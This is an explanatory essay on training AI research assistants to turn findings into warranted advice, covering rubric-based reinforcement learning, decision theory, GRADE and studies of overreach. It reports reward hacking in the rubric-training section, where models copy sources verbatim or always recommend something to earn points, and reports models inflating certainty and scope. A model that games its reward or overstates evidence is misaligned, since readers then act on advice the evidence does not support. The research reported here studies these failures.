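# Training AI research assistants to draw decision-relevant implications from findings

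## From findings to advice: what the task is and how models are trained for it

An AI research assistant is a program that takes a question, gathers and analyses relevant material, and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all sell one, usually under some variation of the name "deep research". The people who order these reports often have a decision to make, such as whether to buy a share, how to respond to a security alert or which car to get. An assistant can fail them by reporting facts without explaining what they mean for the decision, or by giving firm advice on evidence too weak to support it.

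### From a question to a report

A research assistant is built around a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This training, and further training after it, enable the model to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. On its own, the model can draw only on what it absorbed from its training text, so developers give it tools: a search engine, a way to open web pages, and often a way to run calculations on a data file. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce the toolkit to a search, a page fetch and a command to stop. They distinguish "deep search", where the system looks for a specific fact, from "deep research", where it turns many sources into a structured analysis and the main difficulty is reconciling them.

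The assistant breaks the question into smaller ones, searches, reads, revises its understanding of the subject and searches again until it has enough to write. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to using AI across the research process, describes very different systems converging on this cycle.

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes an assistant that, at launch, took 5 to 30 minutes to answer a question and could be left to run. OpenAI aimed it at people in finance, science, policy and engineering, and at shoppers choosing a car or a fridge. The company conceded that the assistant was "often failing to convey uncertainty accurately". Models have improved a great deal since then, but conveying uncertainty accurately matters more for advice than for almost anything else in a report.

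Nobody has a good count of how many decisions are based on such reports. According to Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), nearly half of the chat use of its Copilot assistant supports analysis, decisions and problem-solving, compared with 15% for finding information. That is the company's own figure for a general office assistant, and it doesn't separate decisions from analysis. *DRACULA* (2026) has more direct evidence of what users want from research agents (models that take actions in a loop). It groups users' reasons for choosing the actions they wanted an agent to take. In 355 cases, the reason was that the action would give them practical guidance, such as concrete steps, a checklist or a decision framework. So developers have a commercial reason to make reports more actionable, meaning easier to act on.

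### Findings, implications and recommendations

Suppose a café owner wonders whether to open on Sundays. She tried it on eight Sundays last July and August, and asks an assistant to go through the till records.

A finding states what the data show, with their scope and uncertainty, as in "On those eight Sundays the café took 900 euros on average, and less than 700 on three of them."

An implication states what a finding means for a choice someone faces, and under what conditions. An example is "If a Sunday costs you about 700 euros in wages and supplies, opening pays on average in high summer, though not every week. The trial gives no information about winter."

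A recommendation is an implication about what a named party should or should not do, such as "Open on Sundays this July and August, and check the takings after four weeks."

The 900-euro average matters to her because her costs are close to that figure. If a Sunday cost only 100 euros to run, opening would make financial sense whether the true average was 800 or 1,000. Information is decision-relevant when it could change which option someone should choose, given the costs and values at stake.

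The assistant could let her down by reporting only the average and a chart of the busiest hours. It could also overreach, which means drawing an implication that is broader, firmer or more prescriptive than the evidence supports. For example, it could tell her to open every Sunday of the year and hire a permanent second cook, when the evidence covers only eight summer Sundays.

Professionals who took part in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), a study of reporting in security operations centres (the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks), complained that many analysis reports merely list facts. These reports leave out whether an alert is genuine, how urgent it is and what to do about it. The participants wanted next actions in order of priority, with urgent steps separated from optional or conditional ones.

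Poorly supported advice is harder to spot, because the report can look complete. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compares AI-written investment reports with professional ones. The AI reports contained nearly every section the prompt asked for and seemed to cover the same topics as the professional reports. The professional report on Apple had detailed revenue projections for individual products, but the AI reports applied one generic forecasting template to every company and left out alternative scenarios. A recommendation to buy that rests on a single set of assumptions may turn out to be right, but the reader cannot tell how far conditions could worsen before it no longer held.

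Yu and colleagues describe an error, "synthesis hallucination", that could produce this kind of report. The agent lacks the evidence to complete a structure the task requires, and it fills the gap from the model's training instead of from the sources it retrieved. A compulsory "Recommendations" heading is an obvious place for this to happen.

Fixing one failure can cause the other, so it helps to measure them separately. *Where Research Ideation Begins* (2026) does this for a related task, in which a model points out limitations of a scientific paper that could lead to new work. Human raters judged whether a researcher could turn each statement into a concrete next experiment and, separately, whether it was true of the paper as written. A generic criticism can be true without being useful. Raters also compared pairs of statements directly, and were told to call it a tie when one was accurate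 but generic and the other was specific but inaccurate. That may be reasonable for brainstorming, where a false lead might waste an afternoon. For the café owner, the specific but wrong report is worse, because it could lead her to pay a cook all winter, while a generic one would only waste her time.

### How a score becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For a sum, a simple program can set the reward by comparing the result with the known answer. A report on Sunday opening has no such answer, so developers increasingly use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the main attraction of rubrics as being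 that people can read them. The criteria show where each point came from, so a reader can see why one answer beat another, which a single overall score doesn't reveal.

In a worked example from *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the task is to judge whether social media has done society more good than harm. A response earns five points for covering at least five areas of society and three for discussing laws or regulation. It loses four points for uncited blanket statements, especially about mental health.

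The grader is the person or model that decides whether each criterion is met. Training requires far more verdicts than people could supply, so the grader is usually another language model. Its instructions matter as much as the list of criteria. In the same worked example, one response scores five points if the grader may only answer yes or no, but three if it may award half marks, because the response only partly meets the criterion that penalises uncited generalisations.

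Developers can also write criteria for advice. *TVIR* (2026), a project on reports that mix text and images, includes one called "Actionable Forward-Looking Insight", scored out of ten. The top band is for clear, specific and well-justified implications or recommendations that follow from the analysis, while a score of 3 or 4 is for advice that is mostly vague or boilerplate. Because one score covers both concreteness and justification, the grader has to trade one against the other. For example, specific, confident advice with no justification does not deserve the top band, but it does not fit the description of a 3 or 4 either.

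*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to train a small open research model. The model makes several attempts at the same question, each with its own searches and final answer. A judge model marks every answer against each criterion in the rubric as unmet, half met or met, and the weighted marks combine into one score per answer. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored better than the others, without giving it any explanation of why they were better. This repeats over thousands of questions.

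This stage raised the model's average score on four tests of long-form research from 53.9 to 65.6. Those tests also use rubrics, so the gain shows that training on rubrics raises rubric scores, but not that anyone would make better decisions with the reports.

Reward hacking means raising the score used in training while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. Shao and colleagues give the example of a model copying passages word for word from its sources, which makes its citations look precise but adds nothing to the answer. Shan and Shao treat the problem as overfitting, in which the model adapts to the particular wording of a brittle rubric and drifts from the broader standard its writers had in mind. The same could happen with advice. If a criterion awards points for a concrete recommendation, a model can earn them by always making one, whatever the evidence.

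### Why advice is harder to grade than a fact

A grader can check the café's average by adding up eight numbers and dividing, but can't check in the same way whether the owner should open on Sundays. Sharma and colleagues observe that research tasks of this kind often have no single correct answer, and Shao and colleagues add that the questions are under-specified, so many notions of a good answer are plausible. Waiting for the outcome helps only so much, because good advice can still be followed by poor sales if, for example, July is rainy.

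Two reports can also differ and both be sound. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a pair of reports on Japan's elderly consumer market up to 2050. One estimates total demand, which could hold steady if spending per person rises as the elderly population shrinks, and warns that the estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. The other divides the market by age, income and living arrangements, and suggests home care and delivery for older people who live alone and travel for active retirees. The first would probably be more useful to a finance ministry, and the second to a company choosing a product.

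To test how well a machine can make such comparisons, Wu and colleagues collected 360 reports from nine assistants on 40 tasks and had people compare 80 pairs of them. Their automated evaluator agreed with people on 69 pairs, which is a strong result. Its misses included all seven pairs that people called a tie, because it named a winner in each. When judging which report had better evidence, it agreed with people only 59% of the time, the lowest rate among the five dimensions tested. This is a problem because overreach should show up in the evidence.

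The reasoning scores come entirely from head-to-head comparisons, so they average 50 across the nine assistants however good or bad the whole group is. Claude Research, for instance, gets 87 out of 100 for doing what the task asked and 52 for reasoning, but this gap doesn't show that assistants reason worse than they follow instructions. The scores are more reliable for comparing assistants with each other. LongCat's assistant and ChatGPT Deep Research are within a point of each other on fulfilling the task, but LongCat's leads by almost eight points on reasoning and trails by two and a half on evidence.

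Advice also depends on the reader. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, gave agents the same task twice and changed one fact about the user. In one case, a student planning to backpack around Southeast Asia was male in one version and female in the other. The research stayed much the same, but the advice changed. In an exploratory analysis, both versions looked into the same broad sub-question in 363 of 390 comparisons. On a scale where 0 means no difference between the two versions and 1 means that every pair differed in the direction the changed fact suggested, search requests scored 0.15 and final recommendations scored 0.83.

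Those numbers have had little human checking. Language models did the labelling and could reach a verdict on the final reports in only 63% of pairs. The surviving human audit covers just 13 items, on which the two main reviewers agreed 62% of the time. The study also measures whether advice changed with the user, not whether it improved. Still, the basic result is hard to dispute, and it means that a grader who knows nothing about the reader cannot properly mark the advice. Assistants also struggle when they lack information about the reader. When Sharma and colleagues tested leading assistants in 2025, all satisfied less than 68% of the rubrics on average, mainly because they missed context that the user had left implicit and reasoned poorly about the material they retrieved.

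Even experts reading the same text disagree. In *Where Research Ideation Begins*, three doctoral-level specialists in the field chose the more useful of two statements, and their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed somewhat more, at 0.58, on the separate questions of whether a statement was actionable and whether it was true.

The café owner has reasons that her till records don't show. For example, Sunday may be her only full day with her children. Without knowing this, an assistant can still tell her that opening on Sundays in summer would bring in roughly 200 euros a week after costs, and that she should stay closed if a free Sunday is worth more to her than that. This answer is concrete and stays within the evidence. Can developers train models to give implications like this one, and test that they do, without also teaching them to overreach?

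## What makes an implication warranted and useful

To reward a model for implications like the one about summer Sundays, developers need a standard that covers both usefulness and support. Decision theory, the study of how to choose between options with uncertain results, deals with usefulness. Its basic rule is to choose the option with the best expected result, which is the average of its possible results weighted by how likely each one is.

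### A worked example: clinic reminders

Suppose a clinic tests phone reminders in a trial with a little under 1,000 patients in each group. Attendance is 70% without reminders and 74% with them, a difference of 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 8. A reminder costs $2, and a missed visit costs the clinic $40.

For every 100 appointments, the clinic would spend $200 on reminders and avoid an average of four missed visits, worth $160 at $40 each. A rollout would therefore lose 40 cents per appointment, even if the true effect is exactly what the trial estimated.

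A break-even threshold is the value of some quantity at which two options are equally good. Sending reminders breaks even when the effect multiplied by the cost of a missed visit equals the price of a reminder. With the other two values held fixed, that happens at an effect of 5 percentage points ($2 ÷ $40), a missed-visit cost of $50 ($2 ÷ 0.04) or a reminder price of $1.60 ($40 × 0.04).

The manager can compare these thresholds with things she knows that the trial did not measure. If a missed scan costs the clinic $90, each scan reminder would gain it $1.60, provided reminders work as well for scans as for the visits in the trial. The $40 also leaves out the benefit to patients. If the manager thinks getting a patient seen on time is worth another $10, the whole scheme breaks even.

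The manager's choice depends on whether the effect exceeds 5 points, though much of the discussion of such a trial would be about whether the interval excludes zero. If we assume the effect is normally distributed around 4 points, the interval's width implies a standard deviation of about 2.04. Reminders then have about a 97.5% chance of helping at all and about a 31% chance of helping by more than 5 points. This calculation uses only the trial's data, so 31% would be too high if similar clinics had found effects of only 2 points.

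Before deciding whether to run another trial, the clinic can estimate the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning something before choosing. The upper limit is the value of learning the true effect. There is a 69% chance the manager would find that reminders don't pay for themselves, and she would not send them, as she already planned. There is a 31% chance she would send them instead and gain about 53 cents per appointment on average. Perfect information is therefore worth about $0.16 per appointment (0.31 × $0.53).

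A formula gives the same figure. The net gain per appointment has a mean of −$0.40 and a standard deviation of $0.82, so the threshold is 0.40 ÷ 0.82 = 0.49 standard deviations above the mean. The value of perfect information is 0.82 × [φ(0.49) − 0.49 × (1 − Φ(0.49))] ≈ $0.16, where φ(0.49) is the height of the standard normal curve at 0.49 and Φ(0.49) is the area to its left.

For a clinic with 10,000 appointments a year, perfect information would be worth at most $1,600 a year. A second trial of the same size would leave some uncertainty, so it would be worth only about half as much, before subtracting its cost. Persuading the supplier to charge $1.50 would turn the expected loss into a gain of 10 cents per appointment without any research. If a reminder cost $10, the break-even effect would be 25 points, so far outside the interval that more research on the effect would be worth almost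 nothing.

An assistant could overreach by writing up this trial as "Reminders significantly improve attendance. The clinic should introduce them for all patients this month." This recommendation is highly actionable because it names an action, an actor and a time, but it leaves out the costs, and a manager who followed it should expect to lose money.

A version that only described the findings would say, "Attendance was 74% with reminders and 70% without, a difference of 4 points (95% interval 0 to 8)." This is correct, but the manager has to work out the implications herself, and she might take it as good news.

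A warranted implication would be, "At $2 a reminder and $40 a missed visit, sending reminders to everyone isn't worthwhile, because you should expect to lose about 40 cents per appointment. Reminders would save money if the price fell below $1.60, or if a missed visit costs you more than $50. They are unlikely to save money at today's price (about a 31% chance). I'd suggest seeking a cheaper quote before paying for another trial." This is as actionable as the first version, and the manager can check each step.

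### How medical panels move from evidence to advice

The clinic's manager could express almost everything in dollars, but the panels that write medical guidelines usually can't, because they have to weigh pain, side effects, survival and inconvenience against each other. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 100 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization, according to *Striving for High‐Quality Clinical Guidelines*, an editorial in a gastroenterology journal. Researchers also judge language models' recommendations against GRADE-based guidelines.

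GRADE separates the certainty of evidence from the strength of a recommendation. Certainty is how confident one can be that the estimated effect is close to the true one, and it is rated high, moderate, low or very low. *Therapeutic management of axial spondyloarthritis* (López-Medina, Montilla-Morales et al., 2026) summarises a Spanish guideline that uses GRADE for an inflammatory disease of the spine. The guideline panel rated certainty separately for each important outcome. It considered the design and quality of the studies, whether their results agreed, how directly they applied to the question, how precise the estimates were and whether unfavourable results might have gone unpublished.

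Recommendations are either strong or conditional (many guidelines say "weak"). The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* of a chronic failure of transplanted lungs explains the difference in terms of what informed patients would do. All or almost all would follow a strong recommendation. Most would follow a conditional one, but a substantial number would not, so the doctor should take time to find out what the individual patient wants. Readers can therefore take a conditional recommendation as a sign that the best option depends on personal values.

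Panels use a structured form called the Evidence-to-Decision framework to get from the certainty of evidence to the strength of a recommendation. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations for the Appropriate Use of Diagnostic Tests* (Fainardi, Riccò and colleagues, 2026) used it for allergy tests in children. The panel considered how serious the problem is, the good and bad effects of each option, the certainty of the evidence and what patients value. It also considered the resources needed and how certain those estimates were, cost-effectiveness, equity, and whether the option was acceptable and feasible. The clinic example covers only a few of these. It omits equity, for instance, which would matter if the patients who miss most visits have no phone.

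*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version of the system. Panels start with evidence on what patients value and choose the smallest difference in each outcome that patients would consider important. This difference is somewhat like the clinic's 5-point threshold, but it comes from patients' perceptions instead of a calculation of costs. When a panel takes an individual patient's perspective, it gives priority to benefits, harms, burdens and certainty. *Core GRADE 7* treats costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity as secondary considerations, which matter most when the panel is deciding for a whole population.

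Before rating certainty, a panel has to decide what it wants to be certain of. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is about choosing this target and judging precision. The choice matters a lot in the clinic example, because the trial gives good reason to believe that reminders have some effect but little reason to believe that the effect exceeds 5 points. A report that said only that the evidence was "fairly strong" would hide this difference.

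Panels using the simplified version generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. When certainty is low, they make conditional recommendations "under all but special circumstances". The Spanish panel allowed a strong recommendation on weaker evidence only if the expected benefits clearly outweighed the potential harms or the statement reflected widely accepted standards of care.

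Decision theory supports the first ground. If the clinic's reminders cost 10 cents instead of $2, the break-even effect would be a quarter of a point, and the chance of exceeding it would be about 97%. The estimate would be no more precise, but firm advice to send reminders would be reasonable because the clinic would risk little. The second ground is weaker. Doctors can follow a custom for decades without good evidence, so a reader needs to know when a strong recommendation rests on custom.

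The Spanish panel also declined to make a definitive recommendation on whether certain drugs slow structural damage in the spine, because it judged the evidence insufficient. It still suggested that doctors consider what predicts such damage when choosing a treatment. A rubric should be able to reward an answer like this, so it shouldn't award points only for recommendations.

Using the framework doesn't guarantee that the reasons determine the advice. After using it, each member of the allergy panel scored the strength of every recommendation from 0 to 9, and the average scores set the final rating. An average doesn't show whether benefit, cost or something else determined the result. The editorial objects to using GRADE in name only and asks panels to carry out its steps without "ad hoc modifications". Similarly, an AI report can have every expected heading without showing a grader whether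 its reasons determined its advice.

### How intelligence analysts separate judgment from evidence

Intelligence analysts seldom have a trial to work from, and their readers can't wait for one. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for their reports in its directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The agencies already use these rules as a kind of rubric for evaluating finished reports.

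One rule requires analysts to address the implications of their information, including "factors affecting opportunities for action". Another requires them to separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. When an argument depends on an assumption, analysts should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. In the clinic report, the $40 cost of a missed visit is such an assumption, and the advice would change if the actual cost passed the $50 threshold. Where appropriate, analysts should also name indicators that would alter their judgment, such as a lower quote from the supplier.

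The directive also gives probability words fixed ranges. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45%, "likely" means 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. By this scale, reminders are unlikely to pay at today's price. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because confidence describes how good the basis for a judgment is, while likelihood describes the event. "It is unlikely that reminders would pay. We have moderate confidence in this, because it rests on one trial" is clear. "We are moderately confident that reminders are unlikely to pay" could leave the manager unsure whether the odds or the evidence are moderate.

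Analysts could satisfy many of these rules by saying as little as possible, but the directive also requires them to present all judgments that would be useful to the reader, and not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". It is a good model for a rubric because it treats both excessive caution and unsupported claims as faults. However, it provides no evidence that following its requirements leads to better decisions.

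### How often people overreach

Human experts go beyond their evidence too. Much of the research on this concerns observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to people without randomly assigning them to a treatment. If people who take a vitamin live longer, the vitamin may be helping them, or they may have been healthier or richer to begin with. Advice to take the vitamin makes sense only if the vitamin is the cause. *Observational studies often make clinical practice recommendations* (Prasad et al., 2013) examined this problem.

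Haber, Wieten and colleagues, in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, later examined 1,170 non-randomised studies published in 18 prominent journals between 2010 and 2019. Reviewers looked for sentences that told readers how they might use the results, excluding general calls for more research, and found such recommendations in 34% of abstracts. They read a third of the articles in full, and 60% of those had a recommendation in the discussion section.

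The reviewers then rated how much each recommendation, and the sentence stating the main result, depended on a causal relationship. In 44.5% of the abstracts that contained a recommendation, the advice implied more causality than the result did. The two matched in 40%, and the advice was more cautious in 15%. A typical mismatch would be an abstract that reports only that a food "is associated with" heart disease but advises people to eat less of it.

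Haber and colleagues did not assess the strength of the evidence or whether the claims were appropriate, so we can't conclude that 44.5% of the recommendations were unwarranted. A good observational study can support a causal conclusion. The ratings were also subjective. Agreement between two reviewers working independently was only 0.29 out of 1 on how causal a result sounded. It was 0.70 on the recommendations, though most abstracts had no recommendation to rate.

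*Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* shows that diabetes guidelines sometimes describe a relationship in more causal terms than the study they cite. The stronger wording may still be a fair reading of the study, because researchers who set out to estimate a causal effect often avoid causal words in their conclusions, leaving guideline writers to decide whether such words are justified. A grader that only compares how strong the two sentences sound would wrongly mark a fair reading as overreach, so it needs to know how the study was designed.

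Press releases give clearer evidence about advice, because one can compare a release with the paper it announces. In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 health-related releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, together with the papers and 668 news stories. They graded advice on four levels, from none to explicit advice to the public. Of the 213 cases with some advice in the paper, the release or the news, 85 (40%) had a release that gave more direct or explicit advice than the paper.

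When a press release exaggerated the advice, 58% of the news stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not. Some journalists therefore added their own exaggerations, but much of the exaggeration was already in the universities' releases. Sumner and colleagues used the papers as their baseline and did not check whether the papers' own advice was justified, so the true rate of overreach could be higher. Their study is also observational. It shows that exaggeration in releases and in news goes together, but not that one causes the other.

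Press releases with exaggerated advice did not clearly get more news coverage. About 59% of them led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was also no sign that caveats put journalists off. Releases with a caveat about a causal claim got somewhat more coverage, though few releases had one. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants advice to be both popular and careful, but we can't tell from them how the same release would have fared if written differently.

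The habit also varies with who is writing. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (Wang and Yu, 2025) analysed more than 90,000 abstracts by computer and found causal language more common among less experienced authors and smaller teams. The study counted wording and did not check each claim against its evidence, but if the strength of the evidence alone determined the wording, experience and team size should matter less. The habit may also be correctable. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that overstated causal claims became less common in press releases after the research on them appeared.

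### Should researchers recommend at all?

One way to prevent unsupported recommendations is to make none, which is the official position of US intelligence. ODNI's archived web page *Objectivity* states that the intelligence community informs decisions but "does not make policy recommendations". ICD 203 suggests why when it warns against letting a preference for a policy influence an analyst's judgments. Someone who has publicly recommended a policy has a reason to interpret later evidence as supporting it.

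A second argument is that the decision belongs to the person who has to live with its consequences. Setting out the options and their likely results lets the café owner, for example, judge what a free Sunday is worth.

However, readers can still draw a recommendation when a researcher leaves it out. Haber and colleagues argue that the scarcity of explicit recommendations, though it may look like proper caution, invites readers to infer causes on their own, because there is often no other useful way to read the result. They want authors to state clearly which decision a study can inform, and how far, and they see little benefit in banning causal words. An explicit recommendation also gives critics something definite to test. A list of options isn't neutral, because whoever writes it chooses what to include. If the list for the clinic contained only "reminders for everyone" and "no reminders",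 the manager might never think of asking for a lower price.

The two sides are closer than they seem, and mainly disagree about who should make the final recommendation. Intelligence analysts still have to explain what their findings mean for their readers, and GRADE panels are expected to state the values behind their advice. A research assistant should decide whether to recommend an option by considering whether the reader's values would change which one is best. At 10 cents a reminder, almost any manager should send them, and withholding the recommendation would only make her work out the obvious. At $2, an assistant that knows the clinic's costs can advise against a rollout. If it doesn't know them, it should give the break-even threshold or ask.

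Researchers also debate what makes findings useful in fields with no obvious customer, such as interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that people should judge interpretability research partly by the decisions it makes possible outside the field, meaning decisions that people would not have made without the insight. This is close to the definition of decision-relevant information. At a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

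Orgad and colleagues' standard has two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely a piece of research specifies an action, from a vague remark that the results "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A paper can recommend a precise action with little evidence that it helps, much like the overreaching reminder advice. Orgad and colleagues therefore want researchers to name their audience, propose an action, carry it out where possible and compare it with simpler alternatives. The comparison matters because a developer has no reason to act on an interpretability finding if a better prompt would get the same result. They acknowledge that ordinary prompting or further training often works better than interpretability methods for steering a model's behaviour.

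Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, an interpretability researcher who defends curiosity-driven work because nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful action. They reply that they want actionability to be a standard for judging research, and don't require every project to be useful immediately. But a standard that affects which papers get published also affects which ones researchers write. One of their own examples supports Bau. A 2021 paper proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory that stores and retrieves associations. They rate it low on both concreteness and validation, yet it helped inspire later methods for editing the facts stored in a model. If the researchers had needed a recommendation to publish it, they would have had to make one up.

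## How models overreach when they interpret findings

Language models learned to write about research from human-written text, including many overstated abstracts and press releases. Researchers have begun to measure how far models go beyond their sources. A model can make a claim too broad or too firm, or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. It can also judge the evidence correctly when asked directly, then write a report that obscures that judgment.

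### Claims broader than the study

For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten models had written of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Two experts coded whether the conclusions in each text were broad or restricted, and a third checked a sample without knowing who or what had written it.

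The café's average of 900 euros over eight summer Sundays can illustrate the coding. A summary could broaden this into a generic, a statement about a whole category without quantities ("Sunday opening brings in good money"). It could also change the past tense to the present ("the café takes 900 euros on a Sunday") or turn a description into advice ("the café should open on Sundays").

A trial found that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary omitted the doses and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety, which the trial's conclusion didn't mention.

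Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 76 to 93 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries of them, depending on the prompt. Across LLaMA 3.3 70B, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the share of summaries with broad conclusions was 26 to 73 percentage points higher than the share of original abstracts. For Claude models, the difference was at most 20 points.

Short summaries don't have to be broad. Specialists had summarised the same 100 articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, and their conclusions were not detectably broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries. The digest is a demanding comparison because experts write it for other experts, and a university press office might have drawn broader conclusions.

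Shifts from description to advice were rare. Peters and Chin-Yee published the breakdown only for the four older models. Of those models' 1,600 summaries, 40 turned a description into advice and 58 did the reverse. This is reassuring about summaries, but it is weak evidence about research assistants, whose users often ask what to do. A broad finding can also have the same effect as advice, since a doctor who reads that a drug is an effective and safe option may prescribe it without being told to.

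The most obvious remedy, telling models in the prompt not to introduce any inaccuracies, nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek went from 46 broad summaries in 100 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, improving from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who try not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test it. The instruction also didn't indicate that the models should preserve the scope of the findings.

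The study used the original text as its standard and did not test whether the broader claim was true, which it sometimes may be. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its reading of generic claims by citing related findings or a scientific consensus. Other research can support a claim that a single trial can't. But someone who asked for a summary of one paper can't see that the broader claim draws on other sources, and the published literature leaves out many studies that found no effect.

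### Wording firmer than the evidence

A rewrite can make a claim sound more certain without widening its scope. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, using newer models than Peters and Chin-Yee had. They asked models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, to rewrite the scientific sentences as newspaper copy, and to simplify the medical ones for patients. A judge model then decided whether each rewrite or its original sounded more certain, without being shown which was which.

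The table shows the percentage of rewrites that were firmer or softer than the original, for the largest model tested from each of three companies.

| Model | Science news: firmer | Science news: softer | Radiology paraphrase: firmer | Radiology paraphrase: softer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

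All three models strengthened radiology findings more often than they softened them. They diverged on science news, where GPT-5.4 softened twice as many claims as it strengthened. Training every model to hedge more would therefore make some of GPT-5.4's errors worse.

Repeated paraphrasing can make overstatement worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% were firmer than the original after one round and 40% after five. A research assistant may pass a finding through notes, a summary and a draft, so the same drift could happen within a single report. With the scientific sentences, however, most of the change came in the first rewrite.

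An explicit instruction to preserve certainty made rewrites about as likely to overstate it as to understate it, but about 40% of rewrites still changed how certain the claim sounded. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, gave contradictory results. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the lowest setting cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, while Belem and colleagues found that it increased changes in certainty. The exact rates also depend on the model used as a judge, since people agreed only weakly about which of two sentences was more certain (about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the judge model tracked the average human opinion better than a typical individual did.

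Firmly worded advice does the most harm when the right choice depends on the patient. In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) took 59 statements from four European guidelines on colorectal disease, wrote a short patient case for each, and asked GPT-5 what current guidelines would recommend. Three specialists then judged whether each answer agreed with the guideline and, separately, whether its tone suited the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. They called an answer miscalibrated if, for instance, it used "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation.

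GPT-5 agreed with the guideline in 54 of the 59 cases (91.5%), but its tone was calibrated in only 44 (74.6%). The miscalibration occurred mostly where the guideline panels had been cautious. For the 15 weak recommendations, GPT-5 got the content right in 14 cases but the tone right in only five. Its tone was right for 8 of 18 statements with low-quality evidence, compared with 37 of 41 with better evidence. Maida and colleagues call this certainty inflation. In GRADE's terms, the model words conditional recommendations as if they were strong.

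A second prompt asked GPT-5 to match its wording to the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. Calibrated answers rose to 56 of 59 (94.9%).

That is a big improvement for one extra sentence, but the study is small. With only 15 weak recommendations, the true rate of calibrated answers under the first prompt could plausibly be from 15% to 58%. The subgroup counts are also off by one, since 38 calibrated answers on strong recommendations and five on weak ones make 43, not 44. Maida and colleagues ran each question once, so nobody knows how much the answers would vary between runs. The raters knew the correct strength and evidence quality when they scored the tone. They could probably also tell which answers came from the second prompt, because mentioning a "weak recommendation" would reveal it.

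A prompt nearly solved the problem here, while Belem and colleagues' instruction left 40% of rewrites changed. One likely reason is that guideline panels publish an explicit grade for each recommendation, which the model can repeat. Most findings that a research assistant handles have no such grade, only a word like "may" in the sentence.

### Interpretations that don't follow

An assistant that analyses data can misinterpret its own results without distorting what anyone else wrote. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal, then runs analyses and reads papers for up to 12 hours before writing its reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had expert scientists mark each of 102 statements from three of these reports as supported or refuted.

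The experts supported 47 of 55 statements about data analysis (85.5%) and 23 of 28 about the literature (82.1%), but only 11 of 19 that interpreted or combined results (57.9%). The last sample is so small that, even if its statements were independent of each other, the true rate for interpretations could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The evaluation also came from the people who built the system, though they had no obvious reason to make its interpretations look bad.

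When judging an interpretation, the experts had to assume that the reported results were correct and assess only whether the inference was reasonable. Faulty data therefore can't explain the eight failures.

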